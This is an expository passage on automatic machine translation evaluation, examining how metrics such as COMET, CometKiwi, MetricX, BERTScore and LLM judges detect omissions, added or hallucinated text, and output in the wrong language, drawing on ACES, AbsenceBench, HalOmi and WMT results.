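To construct the omission examples in *ACES*, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) started from a source sentence and its human reference and used a script from *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2022).

1. The script deletes randomly chosen constituents (phrases that form a grammatical unit) from the source.
2. A translation model, M2M100, translates both the full and the shortened source.
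3. The script keeps the pair only if deleting words from the full translation can produce the shorter one.
4. The full translation becomes the good candidate and the shorter one the incorrect candidate. Both go with the original source and reference.

One source sentence mentions a cruise "to interesting cities on the Danube". The translation of the shortened source mentions only a cruise, and it reads well. Cutting words from a finished translation instead could leave broken grammar that gives the error away. For language pairs in which the good translations overlapped little with the references (a BLEU score below 13), Amrhein and colleagues also checked the examples by hand.

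The good translation in a pair can still have errors. In a French example about tornadoes, the complete version has "a column-shaped low-pressure air turbine" and the incomplete one drops "column-shaped". Both wrongly use "turbine" for the source's whirlwind. A tagger that marks only "turbine" in both scores them equally, which counts as a failure.

Step 3 also makes the good candidate longer in every pair, so a program that only counted words would get a τ of 1. chrF, which measures character overlap with the reference, ranks 89% of the omission pairs correctly. A high omission result is weak evidence that a scorer has compared the meaning of the two texts.

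Additions can show whether a scorer simply prefers longer text, because the incorrect candidate is longer and a scorer that only counted words would get −1. CometKiwi passes this check, with 0.918 on omissions and 0.536 on additions in 2023. An older reference-free scorer, COMET-QE, got 0.397 on omissions and −0.538 on additions in 2022, so a preference for longer text could account for much of its success on omissions.

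### Do the deletions resemble real omissions?

In a similar test, Vamvas and Sennrich trained a tagger on translations with synthetic omissions made in the same way. The tagger labels each source token as translated or missing. They ran it on new synthetic examples and on real machine translations that Freitag and colleagues' experts had annotated. A flagged segment counts as correct if at least one expert marked an omission anywhere in it.

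| Test data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English→German, synthetic | 94.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| English→German, real | 40.3% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Chinese→English, synthetic | 67.3% | 68.0% | 67.7% |
| Chinese→English, real | 49.6% | 9.4% | 15.9% |

The German tagger found nearly all of the synthetic omissions but only about one in sixteen of the real ones. Rarity doesn't explain the drop in recall, because 14% of the synthetic German segments contained an omission and 10% of the real ones did. Omissions that the experts overlooked don't explain it either, since they would lower precision, not recall. Some of the experts' marks are probably debatable, because an omission counted if only one of three experts marked it, but more than nine in ten would have to be wrong to explain the drop, which is hard to believe. Vamvas and Sennrich conclude that the tagger doesn't generalise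 well from synthetic to real errors.

In one example, a German translation of "medical drug supply" had only the equivalent of "medical supply". A reviewer agreed that content was missing but judged it trivial or possible to infer. In another, a Chinese sentence said that about 50 applications had arrived "at present", and the English translation omitted that phrase. The original experts had marked no accuracy error in either case. A third translation rendered "the next few days" as the German for "the next days", and the reviewer saw nothing wrong because German doesn't need the extra word.

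Real omissions are thus often small and open to dispute, which fits Freitag and colleagues' German data, where few omissions counted as major. Real candidate translations also usually come from different systems and differ in many words, whereas the two translations in an ACES pair are identical except for the deletion.

This doesn't show that COMET-22 or CometKiwi would fail on real omissions, because a tagger trained on one kind of deletion may only have learned patterns specific to the script that made the deletions. But ACES made its pairs with the same script, so its results probably overstate how well scorers detect real omissions.

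### Ways of marking what isn't there

An annotation format can represent an omission in at least three ways. The first is to mark the source words that the translation leaves out, as MQM annotators do. A model can do this too if it labels source tokens as well as output tokens. Vamvas and Sennrich's tagger, for example, has a separate output layer for each. Marking the source identifies the missing content but not where it belongs in the translation.

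SPAN-ACES instead places an empty pair of tags in the translation where words are missing. In an example from the annotation guidelines, a sentence about feral cats omits the words "that were born in", so the tags go between "cats" and "or". An editor can see where to add text but has to check the source to find out what to add.

The third option is a separate omission category, which an annotator or a language model can assign with or without a location. This may be enough for training a scorer, since the usual formulas use only the severity of each error.

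At WMT25, the AIP team prompted two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to copy the translation and insert numbered tags around each error, leaving the tags empty for an omission. GemSpanEval, a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model, quotes the erroneous text and adds neighbouring words until the quotation occurs only once in the translation. This shows which instance of a repeated word is meant, but it requires some text to quote. AutoLQA, a set of fine-tuned GPT models, was designed to produce complete MQM annotations, including categories.

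Lavie and colleagues report an average F1 across all errors of 11.6% for AIP, 13.5% for GemSpanEval and 9.1% for AutoLQA. These figures can't show whether empty tags work, because the official measure compares predicted and human marks at each character of the translation, and an empty tag covers no characters. Under that rule, AIP's omission tags did not affect its score, whether they were correct or false.

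The 2026 experiments by Wang and colleagues used a separate category for omissions. GPT-4o began to identify omissions once the prompt included an example of one, but other changes to the prompt may also have helped. The first prompt left omission out of its list of error types and required the model to copy the wrong text from the target sentence and give its position, which is impossible for text that isn't there. The revised prompt added the category and explained every error type.

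Across all errors, GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators on error location rose slightly, from an F1 of 0.318 to between 0.333 and 0.347, depending on how Wang and colleagues converted its severity ratings. Agreement on error type rose more, from 0.26 to at least 0.35.

### Comparing the full and the shortened source

Vamvas and Sennrich's main proposal in 2022 was a method that needs no training on errors, which they call contrastive conditioning. If a translation leaves out a phrase, it should be a better translation of a source that never had the phrase. An ordinary translation model can test this, because it assigns a probability to every token of a given translation. The score of a translation Y for a source X is the average log-probability of its tokens:

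score(Y | X) = (1 / |Y|) × Σ log p(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The method computes this score for the full source, then recomputes it with each phrase deleted in turn. If deleting a phrase raises the score, the method reports that phrase as missing from the translation.

This version of the train sentence has the right platform but omits the Sunday exception: "The train to Lyon leaves from platform 7 at 14:30." It has eleven tokens, counting the full stop. The probabilities here are invented.

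| Source given to the model | Average log-probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | −0.57 | |
| Without "nach Lyon" | −1.10 | Lower, so "nach Lyon" has a counterpart |
| Without "von Gleis 7" | −1.25 | Lower, so "von Gleis 7" has a counterpart |
| Without "außer sonntags" | −0.31 | Higher, so "außer sonntags" is missing |

The rise in the last row can come from a single token, even though the missing phrase has no token of its own. With the full source, the sentence should continue after "14:30", so the model might give the full stop a probability of only 0.05 (a log-probability of −3.00). Without "außer sonntags" in the source, the sentence should end there, and the probability might be 0.90 (−0.11). If the log-probabilities of the other ten tokens add up to −3.30 in both cases, the average rises from −6.30 / 11 = −0.57 to −3.41 / 11 = −0.31.

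Vamvas and Sennrich used a grammatical parser to choose which phrases to delete, because deleting one word at a time would treat words as independent. Each phrase has to be a complete, unbroken branch of the sentence's parse tree and contain a content word, such as a noun, main verb or number. The method computed about 30 scores per sentence for English to German and 44 for Chinese to English. These counts include the scores for additions, which the method looks for by swapping the two languages.

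On the real translations, the method reached an F1 of 20.4% for omissions in English-to-German translations and 36.5% for Chinese to English, about double the trained tagger's scores. It found 62% of the Chinese-to-English segments with omissions, while the tagger found 9%. But when linguists reviewed the phrases it highlighted as omissions, they confirmed only 36% for English to German and 14% for Chinese to English. Vamvas and Sennrich suggested it as an aid for human editors, and these figures would hardly support using it as an automatic filter.

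### Do language models notice missing text?

Omissions are hard to study in translation because the two texts are in different languages and a good translator may legitimately drop a word. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava et al., 2025) avoids both problems by giving a language model an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers deleted, then asking it to list exactly what is missing. The 4,302 tasks use poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. An ordinary program could solve all of them by comparing the two versions line by line.

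F1 is the right measure here because it penalises false alarms. Without that penalty, a model could score perfectly by repeating the whole original, since it would find every missing line. Five of the 14 models Fu and colleagues tested give an idea of the range of scores.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
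| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% | 14.7% |

Reasoning improved results by only 7.9% on average for the two models tested with and without it, and used about 8,000 extra tokens per task, more than the average task contained. Models did worse on longer poems. They also did worse when fewer lines were missing, perhaps because a run of missing lines is easier to recite than scattered single ones. If these results carry over to translation, a single dropped clause in a long paragraph would be one of the harder omissions to detect.

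Fu and colleagues also tried the reverse task with three models, inserting lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code. The models found almost all the inserted lines in poems (an F1 of about 99.5%) and scored at least 86.2% on code. The comparison with deletion is imperfect because a line about Hogwarts stands out in a poem or a code file even without the original, whereas finding a deleted line always requires comparing the two versions.

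The proposed explanation concerns attention, the mechanism a Transformer (the type of network behind all these models) uses to draw information from other positions in a text. Attention operates on the tokens in the text, so a gap gives it nothing to attend to. To test this, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. The average F1 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and that of Llama 4 Maverick from 40.2% to 62.1%. A row of underscores also helped, but less. These results support the explanation but don't settle it, because the marker also reveals where each missing line was, which would help a model of any design.

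All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are poor evidence about the judges that led WMT26. A newer model might solve AbsenceBench and still miss omissions in translations, since Fu and colleagues tested only literal deletions and told the models to look for them. A judge with a general prompt must check for missing content without being told to.

The attention hypothesis must also account for the results on ACES, where COMET-22 ranks 91% of omission pairs correctly even though it too uses a Transformer encoder. COMET-22 averages the token vectors of each text before comparing them, so a missing phrase can shift the average and lower the score even if the model doesn't locate the gap. Attention may therefore interfere less with detecting that a translation is incomplete than with identifying which part is missing.

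## Additions and hallucinated text

In the 2022 ACES tests, scorers did much worse on additions than on omissions, even though added text appears in the translation and omitted text does not.

Invented text ranges from one phrase to the whole output. Here are three faulty translations of the train sentence:

- An added phrase: "The train to Lyon leaves from platform 7 at 14:30, except on Sundays and public holidays."
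- A faithful start that drifts: "The train to Lyon leaves from platform 7 at 14:30, except on Sundays. The old town is best explored on foot, and many visitors begin at the cathedral."
- Detached text: "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

People call added phrases, drift and detached text hallucinations, but each gives a scorer different evidence. An added phrase leaves a few extra words in a translation that still covers every part of the source. With drift, the extra text can be longer than the translation itself. Detached text matches nothing in the source, though it may be good English.

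### Added phrases on ACES

Moghe and colleagues made the addition pairs with the same script as the omission pairs, but swapped the roles of the two translations. The shortened sentence is the source, so its translation is the good candidate and the translation of the full sentence is the incorrect one. If the script had cut "außer sonntags" from the German notice, a translation ending in "except on Sundays" would contain an addition.

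The surplus phrase therefore has a counterpart in the uncut sentence. It fits the topic and the grammar, and the longer version may even read more naturally, so a scorer cannot detect the error from the candidate alone.

Results on additions varied widely in the 2023 round. BERTScore had a τ of 0.872, which means it ranked 94% of pairs correctly. MetricX-23, a predecessor of MetricX-25, had a τ of −0.027, or 49% of pairs, which is about chance. ReMedy, a newer scorer presented in *Remedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025), is a language model that learns from pairs of translations, much like a reward model. One of its versions shows a similar weakness. The table compares four versions of ReMedy with two older scorers.

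| Scorer | Uses a reference | τ, omissions | τ, additions | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE | No | 0.397 | −0.538 | −0.07 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.918 | 0.536 | 0.73 |
| ReMedy, 2 billion parameters | No | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| ReMedy, 9 billion parameters | No | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| ReMedy, 2 billion parameters | Yes | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| ReMedy, 9 billion parameters | Yes | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

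The average helps test whether scorers simply reward fluent text. A scorer that measured only fluency would favour the longer translation about equally often in both sets, assuming the sets contain similar sentences, which is likely because one script made both. Its gains on omissions would then cancel its losses on additions, leaving an average near zero. COMET-QE fits this pattern, but the other scorers don't, so fluency alone can't explain their weaker results on additions.

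Coverage better explains the results of the small ReMedy model without a reference. The model may check whether each part of the source appears in the translation, but not whether each part of the translation comes from the source. Such a scorer would catch omissions, but both candidates in an addition pair would pass its check, so its choice between them would be close to random. A scorer that checked both directions but also favoured longer text could produce the same two numbers, and the ACES results aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

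BERTScore does check both directions, using the reference. If the reference is "The train to Lyon leaves from platform 7 at 14:30" and a candidate adds "except on Sundays", ten words match perfectly, and each of the three extra words might have a best similarity of 0.5. Precision is then (10 + 3 × 0.5) / 13 = 0.88 and recall is 1, which gives a combined score of 0.94, compared with 1 without the addition.

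Overlap with the reference explains why BERTScore does well, but not why MetricX-23 does badly, since MetricX-23 also has the reference. A reference isn't essential either, as CometKiwi reaches 0.536 without one and the larger ReMedy model does about equally well with or without one. Moghe and colleagues conclude that most scorers tend to disregard the source, and that neural scorers with a reference still rely on surface overlap, which ought to help on additions. BERTScore's method has a drawback outside ACES, because it also penalises harmless words that the reference lacks.

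Training data probably contributes to the problem. Additions made up less than 2% of the errors in Freitag and colleagues' annotations, so a scorer trained on such data has few examples of them to learn from.

### Small additions in real output

Language models make additions that are just as hard to spot. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, studied these additions at Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider. They had noticed that the company's quality estimation model rated some outputs as good when humans had labelled them only adequate. In one example, the English source mentions "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation attributes the programme to North Korea, which the source sentence doesn't name.

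The company's model is a regression scorer built on XLM-RoBERTa, the encoder family COMET also uses. Vasileva and Sim trained it further on synthetic examples of extra text, then compared it with an alignment check. The check uses embeddings to match words in the translation with words in the source, and flags the output if two or more consecutive translated words have no match. Recall in the table is the share of faulty outputs that each method found.

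| Test set | Outputs with surplus text | Recall, quality estimation | Recall, alignment check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small on-topic additions, English→Italian | 22 of 197 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Chat-style openings before a translation, synthetic | 695 of 695 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Mostly refusals and commentary, from WMT24 | 54 of 4,901 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Hallucinations by older German→English systems | 380 of 380 | 0.25 | 0.61 |

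The most surprising failure is on chat-style openings, such as "Sure! Here is a possible translation in Italian:". Any reader would notice these, but the quality estimation model missed 78% of them, even after its extra training. A translation follows the opening, so the failure fits the coverage explanation. The WMT24 result makes both methods look better than they are, because Vasileva and Sim took the clean examples only from translations with a perfect human score.

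The alignment check found 17 of the 22 small additions but also raised 59 false alarms, for a precision of 0.22. The quality estimation model found four and raised no false alarms. All five additions the alignment check missed were one word long, such as the Italian for "breathtaking" added before "sea view".

Some of the false alarms came from ordinary differences between languages. One Italian translation used three words, "avranno a disposizione", for the English "get". Others came from useful additions. A newer system added the Italian for "shop" when translating "Al's was around the corner", as a good human translator might. Only three of the 59 false alarms were clearly of this kind, but better alignment won't solve the problem, because counting unmatched words can't establish whether an addition invents a fact or spells out something the source implies.

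### When a translation starts well and then drifts

CoDrift, a challenge set from WMT25, contains translations that begin faithfully and continue with fluent but irrelevant text. Shaomu Tan and colleagues used a language model to generate several such translations for each source sentence, varying how long the continuation was and how close it stayed to the topic. The set has 3,326 items in three language pairs. Lavie and colleagues report that CometKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy often gave these translations high scores.

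It's easy to see why length and topic would matter to a scorer that averages token vectors, as COMET-22 does. Let d be the share of the translation that is drift, and let c be the cosine similarity between the drift and the source. If the faithful part matches the source perfectly and the vectors are equally long, the similarity between the whole translation and the source is

((1 − d) + d × c) / √((1 − d)² + d² + 2 × d × (1 − d) × c)

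The table applies the formula to four invented cases.

| Share of drift | Unrelated topic (c = 0) | Same topic (c = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Half | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Even if half of the translation is invented but on topic, the similarity falls only to 0.95. This dilution may also be why Vasileva and Sim found LaBSE, a model that represents each sentence as one vector, inadequate for detecting small additions.

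Dilution can't fully explain the CoDrift results, though. CometKiwi and MetricX read the source and the translation together, so they could in principle detect words with no counterpart in the source. They may check only whether the translation covers the source, in which case they would not penalize any continuation that follows a complete translation. Translations in the training data may also seldom go wrong halfway, so that a faithful opening is normally a good sign. Developers can easily catch long drift by comparing the lengths of the source and the translation, but that won't help with a short continuation on the same topic.

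In the most extreme case, the source is empty and the whole translation is invented. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tested scorers on empty strings, and some produced unexpected scores. *Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier version of this test, which also includes wholly unrelated translations, and reports strong robustness. Its scorer is a language model that writes an analysis of accuracy, fluency and completeness before it gives a score, and its instructions list unsupported additions among the accuracy errors. Explicitly asking a scorer to look for additions may therefore help, although translations of an empty source and unrelated translations have no faithful opening that could mislead the scorer.

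### Text with no connection to the source

If a system translates a train timetable as a sentence about friendly staff, any comparison with the source or a reference should reveal the error. The score can still stay high if the scorer relies mainly on how well the text reads, or if its encoder has learned too little of the source language for the comparison to work.

In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) studied how much the language matters. They translated text in 18 directions with a small version of NLLB-200, an open translation model for about 200 languages. Ten directions pair English with Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian or Spanish, and six pair it with Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba, which have much less training data. The other two are between Spanish and Yoruba, a pair absent from the model's training data.

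NLLB seldom hallucinates on clean text, so Dale and colleagues added noisy comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and supplemented a random sample of translations with ones that existing detectors had rated as suspicious. Professional translators marked invented words in the translations and omitted words in the sources. The dataset has 144 to 197 annotated translations for each language direction.

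A word counts as hallucinated only if it has no plausible connection in meaning to any source word; otherwise it's a mistranslation. HalOmi labels one or two invented words as a word-level hallucination, three or more as partial, and all or nearly all as full. In one full hallucination, a German fragment about verified documents became "It's just that I'm not sure what I'm saying." ACES instead classifies invented words as mistranslation. Amrhein and colleagues found real examples for it by reading machine translations in four language directions, then replaced the invented part to create the good candidate.

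Dale and colleagues then tested internal detectors, which use the translation model's own calculations, and external detectors, which use only the source text and its translation. A detector's score is the share of pairs of translations with different severity labels in which it rates the worse translation as worse, so 0.5 is chance. "Either error" combines hallucinations and omissions.

| Detector | What it measures | Hallucinations | Omissions | Either error, high-resource | Either error, low-resource |
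|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob (internal) | How probable the model found its own output | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| ALTI (internal) | How much each output word depended on the source | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| ALTIᵀ (internal) | How much each source word contributed to the output | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Attn-OT (internal) | How unusual the model's attention pattern is | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
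| COMET-QE (external) | Predicted quality | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| LaBSE (external) | Similarity of sentence vectors | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| XNLI (external) | Whether the two texts entail each other | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.52 |

On HalOmi, Seq-Logprob is best at detecting hallucinations, with LaBSE almost level, but Seq-Logprob is close to chance on omissions. This makes sense because a model can assign high probability to every word of a translation that leaves something out. ALTIᵀ is best at detecting omissions because it identifies source words that the model hardly used. COMET-QE reaches only 0.59 on omissions, though it correctly ranked 70% of the scripted omission pairs in ACES. HalOmi is the harder test because it uses real errors and compares translations of different sentences.

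External detectors lose much more performance than Seq-Logprob when the language is poorly represented in their training data. XNLI drops almost to chance and LaBSE falls by 0.16, while Seq-Logprob barely changes. The exception is BLASER 2.0-QE, a quality estimation model built on sentence vectors for a very wide range of languages. It scores 0.85 on high-resource directions and 0.79 on low-resource ones.

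Earlier studies, which covered only German-to-English, reported that ALTI, LaBSE and Attn-OT each improved on Seq-Logprob. That conclusion did not hold across the 18 directions, where Seq-Logprob was the most stable of the four for hallucinations and Attn-OT was barely better than guessing. A faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain Attn-OT's poor performance, because Dale and colleagues came within two percentage points of its published results on the original data. NLLB places about 75% of its attention weight on the end-of-sentence token, which may hide more informative differences, but excluding that token did not solve the problem.

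The ranking also depended on whether the errors were natural. Dale and colleagues provoked extra hallucinations by weakening the connection between the source and the part of the model that generates the translation. On these, ALTI scored 0.83 and Seq-Logprob 0.72, but on natural hallucinations Seq-Logprob scored higher, at 0.79 to ALTI's 0.74. Results on the scripted additions in ACES may also not hold for natural errors.

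HalOmi has its own limits. Its severity labels reflect the number of hallucinated words, regardless of harm, so a Spanish translation that expands "Speaker of the House" to name the House of Representatives counts as containing a hallucination. Internal detectors need access to the translation model, which customers of a commercial service often don't have. All the translations come from one conventional translation model. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark of hallucinations by language models, but it is designed to diagnose those models, not the scorers.

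Learned scorers can be very good at ranking the worst cases, at least from German to English. For fully detached translations, Guerreiro and colleagues report that xCOMET-XXL has an AUROC above 95, meaning it ranks a detached text below a randomly chosen normal translation more than 95% of the time. Yet Vasileva and Sim's quality estimation model caught only 25% of the hallucinations they took from the same collection. The two studies used different models, but they also used different tests, and a scorer can rank a detached text below nearly everything else and still score it above the threshold for flagging it. The sentence about friendly staff is the output 104 times in Vasileva and Sim's data, which they think looks synthetic. However, a translation system whose output is detached from the source might well repeat a stock sentence.

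### Asking language models which candidate is unsupported

One can ask a language model directly whether the source supports everything in a translation. In *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025) showed models a source and two candidates and asked them to pick the hallucinated one. A candidate counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't entail it, meaning it could be false even if the source is true. If the source describes the weather as cold and wet, "cold and windy" is a hallucination, but "cold" alone is not. The definition therefore covers additions and wrong details but excludes pure omissions.

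The translation test has 100 examples for each direction between English and French and between English and German, mostly from ACES. Gogoulou and colleagues compared open models from the Llama 3, Mixtral and EuroLLM families with an entailment classifier that needs little compute. At least one of Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B beat the classifier in every direction except French to English. On a parallel test with English paraphrases, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.90, and Llama 3 70B averaged 0.86 over six prompts.

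Some of Gogoulou and colleagues' paraphrase results differ greatly between prompts, although they conclude that performance is consistent. Llama 3 8B scored 0.35 when asked for the "hallucination" without a definition of the word, and 0.87 when asked which candidate supports the source. The same two prompts gave the 70B model its lowest and highest scores, 0.69 and 0.94. A developer who wants an LLM judge to catch additions should probably describe the error in the prompt rather than rely on the term "hallucination".

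Picking the faulty candidate is also easier than scoring a single translation that may contain no error. But these models are much weaker than Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which led WMT26, so the results are poor evidence of how many additions a current judge would miss.

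## Text in the wrong language or left untranslated

Suppose a user asks for the German train notice in English and the system returns it in French. The translation is fluent, with nothing missing or invented, but someone who reads only English can't use it. A system can also return the German sentence unchanged or leave a few German words untranslated. On the 2022 ACES tests, scorers ranked only 54% of wrong-language pairs correctly on average, their worst result in any category.

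### How a scorer loses track of the language

Most learned scorers rely on a multilingual encoder that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so they can easily miss text in the wrong language. Moghe and colleagues note that multilingual models often achieve this similarity by abstracting away from language-specific information. Most of these models also receive no explicit label for the sentence's language.

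As a simplification, treat each sentence vector as the sum of a meaning part m and a language part ℓ. The difference between a candidate h and a reference r is then

h − r = (m_h − m_r) + (ℓ_h − ℓ_r)

The first bracket is the error in meaning and the second is the mismatch in language. The second shrinks as the encoder becomes more language-neutral, and it is probably smallest for closely related languages. When it is small enough, a translation into the right language with a slight error in meaning can be further from the reference than a perfect translation into a closely related language.

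In quality estimation, the scorer can compare the candidate only with the source. An unchanged copy has the same vector as the source, while any real translation differs from it at least in ℓ. If a scorer has learned only to reward closeness to the source, no translation can score higher than the copy.

CometKiwi also receives no information about which language the user requested. With a German source and a French candidate, its input is the same whether the user wanted French or English. A reference supplies that information indirectly, because it is in the requested language.

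### A related language on ACES

The ACES test has 2,000 pairs built from FLORES-200, a collection of sentences that professionals translated into 200 languages. The worse candidate is always in a language similar to the requested one. In one example, a sentence about the Latin origin of the word "cell" should be in Spanish, but the worse candidate is in Catalan.

| Scorer | Year | Uses a reference | τ | Pairs ranked correctly |
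|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 2022 | Yes | 0.691 | 85% |
| BLEU | 2022 | Yes | 0.661 | 83% |
| BERTScore | 2022 | Yes | 0.563 | 78% |
| COMET-22 | 2022 | Yes | −0.318 | 34% |
| CometKiwi | 2022 | No | −0.359 | 32% |
| GEMBA-MQM | 2023 | No | −0.150 | 43% |
| MetricX-23 | 2023 | Yes | −0.486 | 26% |
| MetricX-23-QE | 2023 | No | −0.702 | 15% |

The 54% average combines two groups of scorers with different results. Scorers based on word and character overlap work well because Catalan text shares fewer strings with a Spanish reference than Spanish text does. Many trained scorers choose the Catalan more often than the Spanish, and the larger versions of CometKiwi do so even more often than the original version.

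Training labels seem to matter too. The 2022 round included MetricX models in two sizes, each with one version trained on direct assessments and another on MQM scores. The smaller model had a τ of 0.521 when trained on direct assessments and −0.126 when trained on MQM scores. For the larger model, the values were 0.250 and −0.321.

COMET-22 shows a similar difference. Its τ was −0.318 in 2022 but 0.078 when WMT ran it as a baseline in 2023, probably because these were different versions of the model. Moghe and colleagues list COMET-22 as trained on both kinds of label, whereas Lavie and colleagues describe the baseline as trained on direct assessments. WMT had also changed how it preprocessed quotation marks, but that affected only about 7% of ACES, while the share of correct pairs rose by 20 percentage points.

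These results have a confound, which Moghe and colleagues acknowledge. The wrong-language text is a human translation, and it is compared with right-language machine output that may have lost some of the meaning. In the "cell" example, the Catalan "que vol dir" corresponds word for word to the reference's "que quiere decir", but the Spanish candidate has "que significa". A scorer that measured meaning perfectly and took no account of language would probably rate the human translation higher nearly every time, which would give a τ close to −1.

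MetricX-23-QE's −0.702 may come from measuring meaning well without checking the language, so it is not evidence of a preference for the wrong language as such. This is still a problem for the user, because the wrong-language text scores higher by a large margin, on average 1.16 times the interquartile range of the scorer's WMT scores.

### One system's output in three languages

Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, avoided most of this confound by using machine output for both texts. They took one system's WMT23 translations of the same English sentences into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese, then swapped the languages. The table shows the average COMET-22 scores, with unrelated sentences and empty output for comparison.

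| Candidate | Russian requested | Ukrainian requested | Chinese requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into the requested language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Russian translation | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Unrelated sentence in the requested language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty output | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

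When both translations are machine output, COMET-22 scores the requested language higher on average, but Russian in place of Ukrainian lowers the score by only 0.025. Lavie and colleagues estimate that when two systems' COMET-22 averages differ by 0.017, there is an 80% chance that annotators would also find a significant difference between them. A system that produced only Russian would therefore look like a somewhat weaker Ukrainian system. If a system produced Russian in one sentence out of twenty, its average would fall by about 0.001, which is too little to notice.

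Translating into a more distant language lowers the score by 0.2 to 0.3, but these translations still score higher than unrelated sentences in the right language. This ordering is defensible because a Chinese translation at least preserves the meaning, even though it is of little use to a Russian reader.

Moghe and colleagues derived error marks from COMET-22's token vectors, and these marks gave a τ of 0.406 on the wrong-language pairs, much better than either result from COMET-22's own score. The encoder therefore keeps some information about the language, but this information has little effect on the final score.

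Scorers can also learn which languages usually get good translations. Average human scores in the WMT data range from 0.51 to 0.91 depending on the language pair. When Zouhar and colleagues removed the lowest quarter of the English-to-German scores and retrained COMET, its average score for the same German test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790, while the Chinese average stayed at 0.770. At least in this case, the model had evidently detected the language and used it to predict typical quality. Its training had not required it to check whether the language was the one requested.

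### Source text left in place

Moghe and colleagues tested the extreme case by using a copy of the whole source sentence as the worse candidate. Most scorers that use a reference had good to almost perfect results. Several reference-free scorers almost always rated the copy higher, as expected from the vector comparison.

CometKiwi and Microsoft's MS-COMET-QE-22 were exceptions and usually ranked the real translation higher. Moghe and colleagues suggest that they may have learned vectors that depend on language. CometKiwi reads the source and the candidate together, so it might also have learned to recognise when the two are identical. But its success may not be dependable. On the full "untranslated" category, which also includes single words, its τ was 0.230 in 2022 and −0.105 in 2023.

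The reference helps here partly because the test pairs dissimilar languages. If the source were Catalan and the requested language Spanish, an untranslated copy of the source would resemble the reference much more, and scorers that use a reference could fail as they do on the related-language test.

A string comparison can catch an exact copy of the source, so the harder cases are single untranslated words. In one translation from French into German, the system rendered "doublage" (dubbing) as "Doubling", which isn't the German word for it. ACES pairs errors like this with two good translations, one that uses the same word as the reference and one that uses a synonym. With the synonym, the τ of reference-based scorers fell by 0.43 on average, while that of reference-free scorers did not change. So reference-based scorers seem to detect untranslated words largely by their mismatch with the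 reference, which helps less when the good translation also differs from the reference.

### Wrong varieties and scripts at WMT25

In 2025, these errors occurred naturally in the output of translation systems. Some systems produced Modern Standard Arabic when WMT had asked for Egyptian Arabic, mixed several languages when asked for Bhojpuri (spoken in India and Nepal), or wrote Serbian in Latin script when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues report that these systems still reached human evaluation because the automatic filter had flagged no major problem.

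They then tested whether scorers could find the worst outputs. They called a translation catastrophic if an annotator gave it less than 10 out of 100, and for each scorer they chose the threshold that best separated catastrophic translations from the rest. The table shows the resulting F1. Because they chose the thresholds using the human labels, these figures are a best case.

| Rater | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Estonian | Icelandic | Russian |
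|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98% | 78% | 86% | 24% | 46% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% | 23% | 54% | 15% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% | 19% | 49% | 16% |
| CometKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% | 14% | 41% | 13% |
| Polyic-3 (fine-tuned encoder, no reference) | 81% | 67% | 33% | 15% | 48% | 12% |
| BERTScore | 84% | 51% | 50% | 16% | 36% | 10% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% | 18% | 44% | 12% |
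| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% | 17% | 41% | 9% |
| sentinel-src (sees only the source) | 76% | 18% | 8% | 14% | 26% | 13% |

The best scorers reached 84% on Arabic, 67% on Bhojpuri and 74% on Serbian, 11 to 14 points below the second annotator. No scorer was best on all three languages. GPT-4.1 was best on Serbian but did poorly on Bhojpuri.

The Arabic scores look high but say little about the scorers, because sentinel-src reached 76% without seeing any translation. If a share p of the translations is catastrophic, a detector that flags everything has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

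F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

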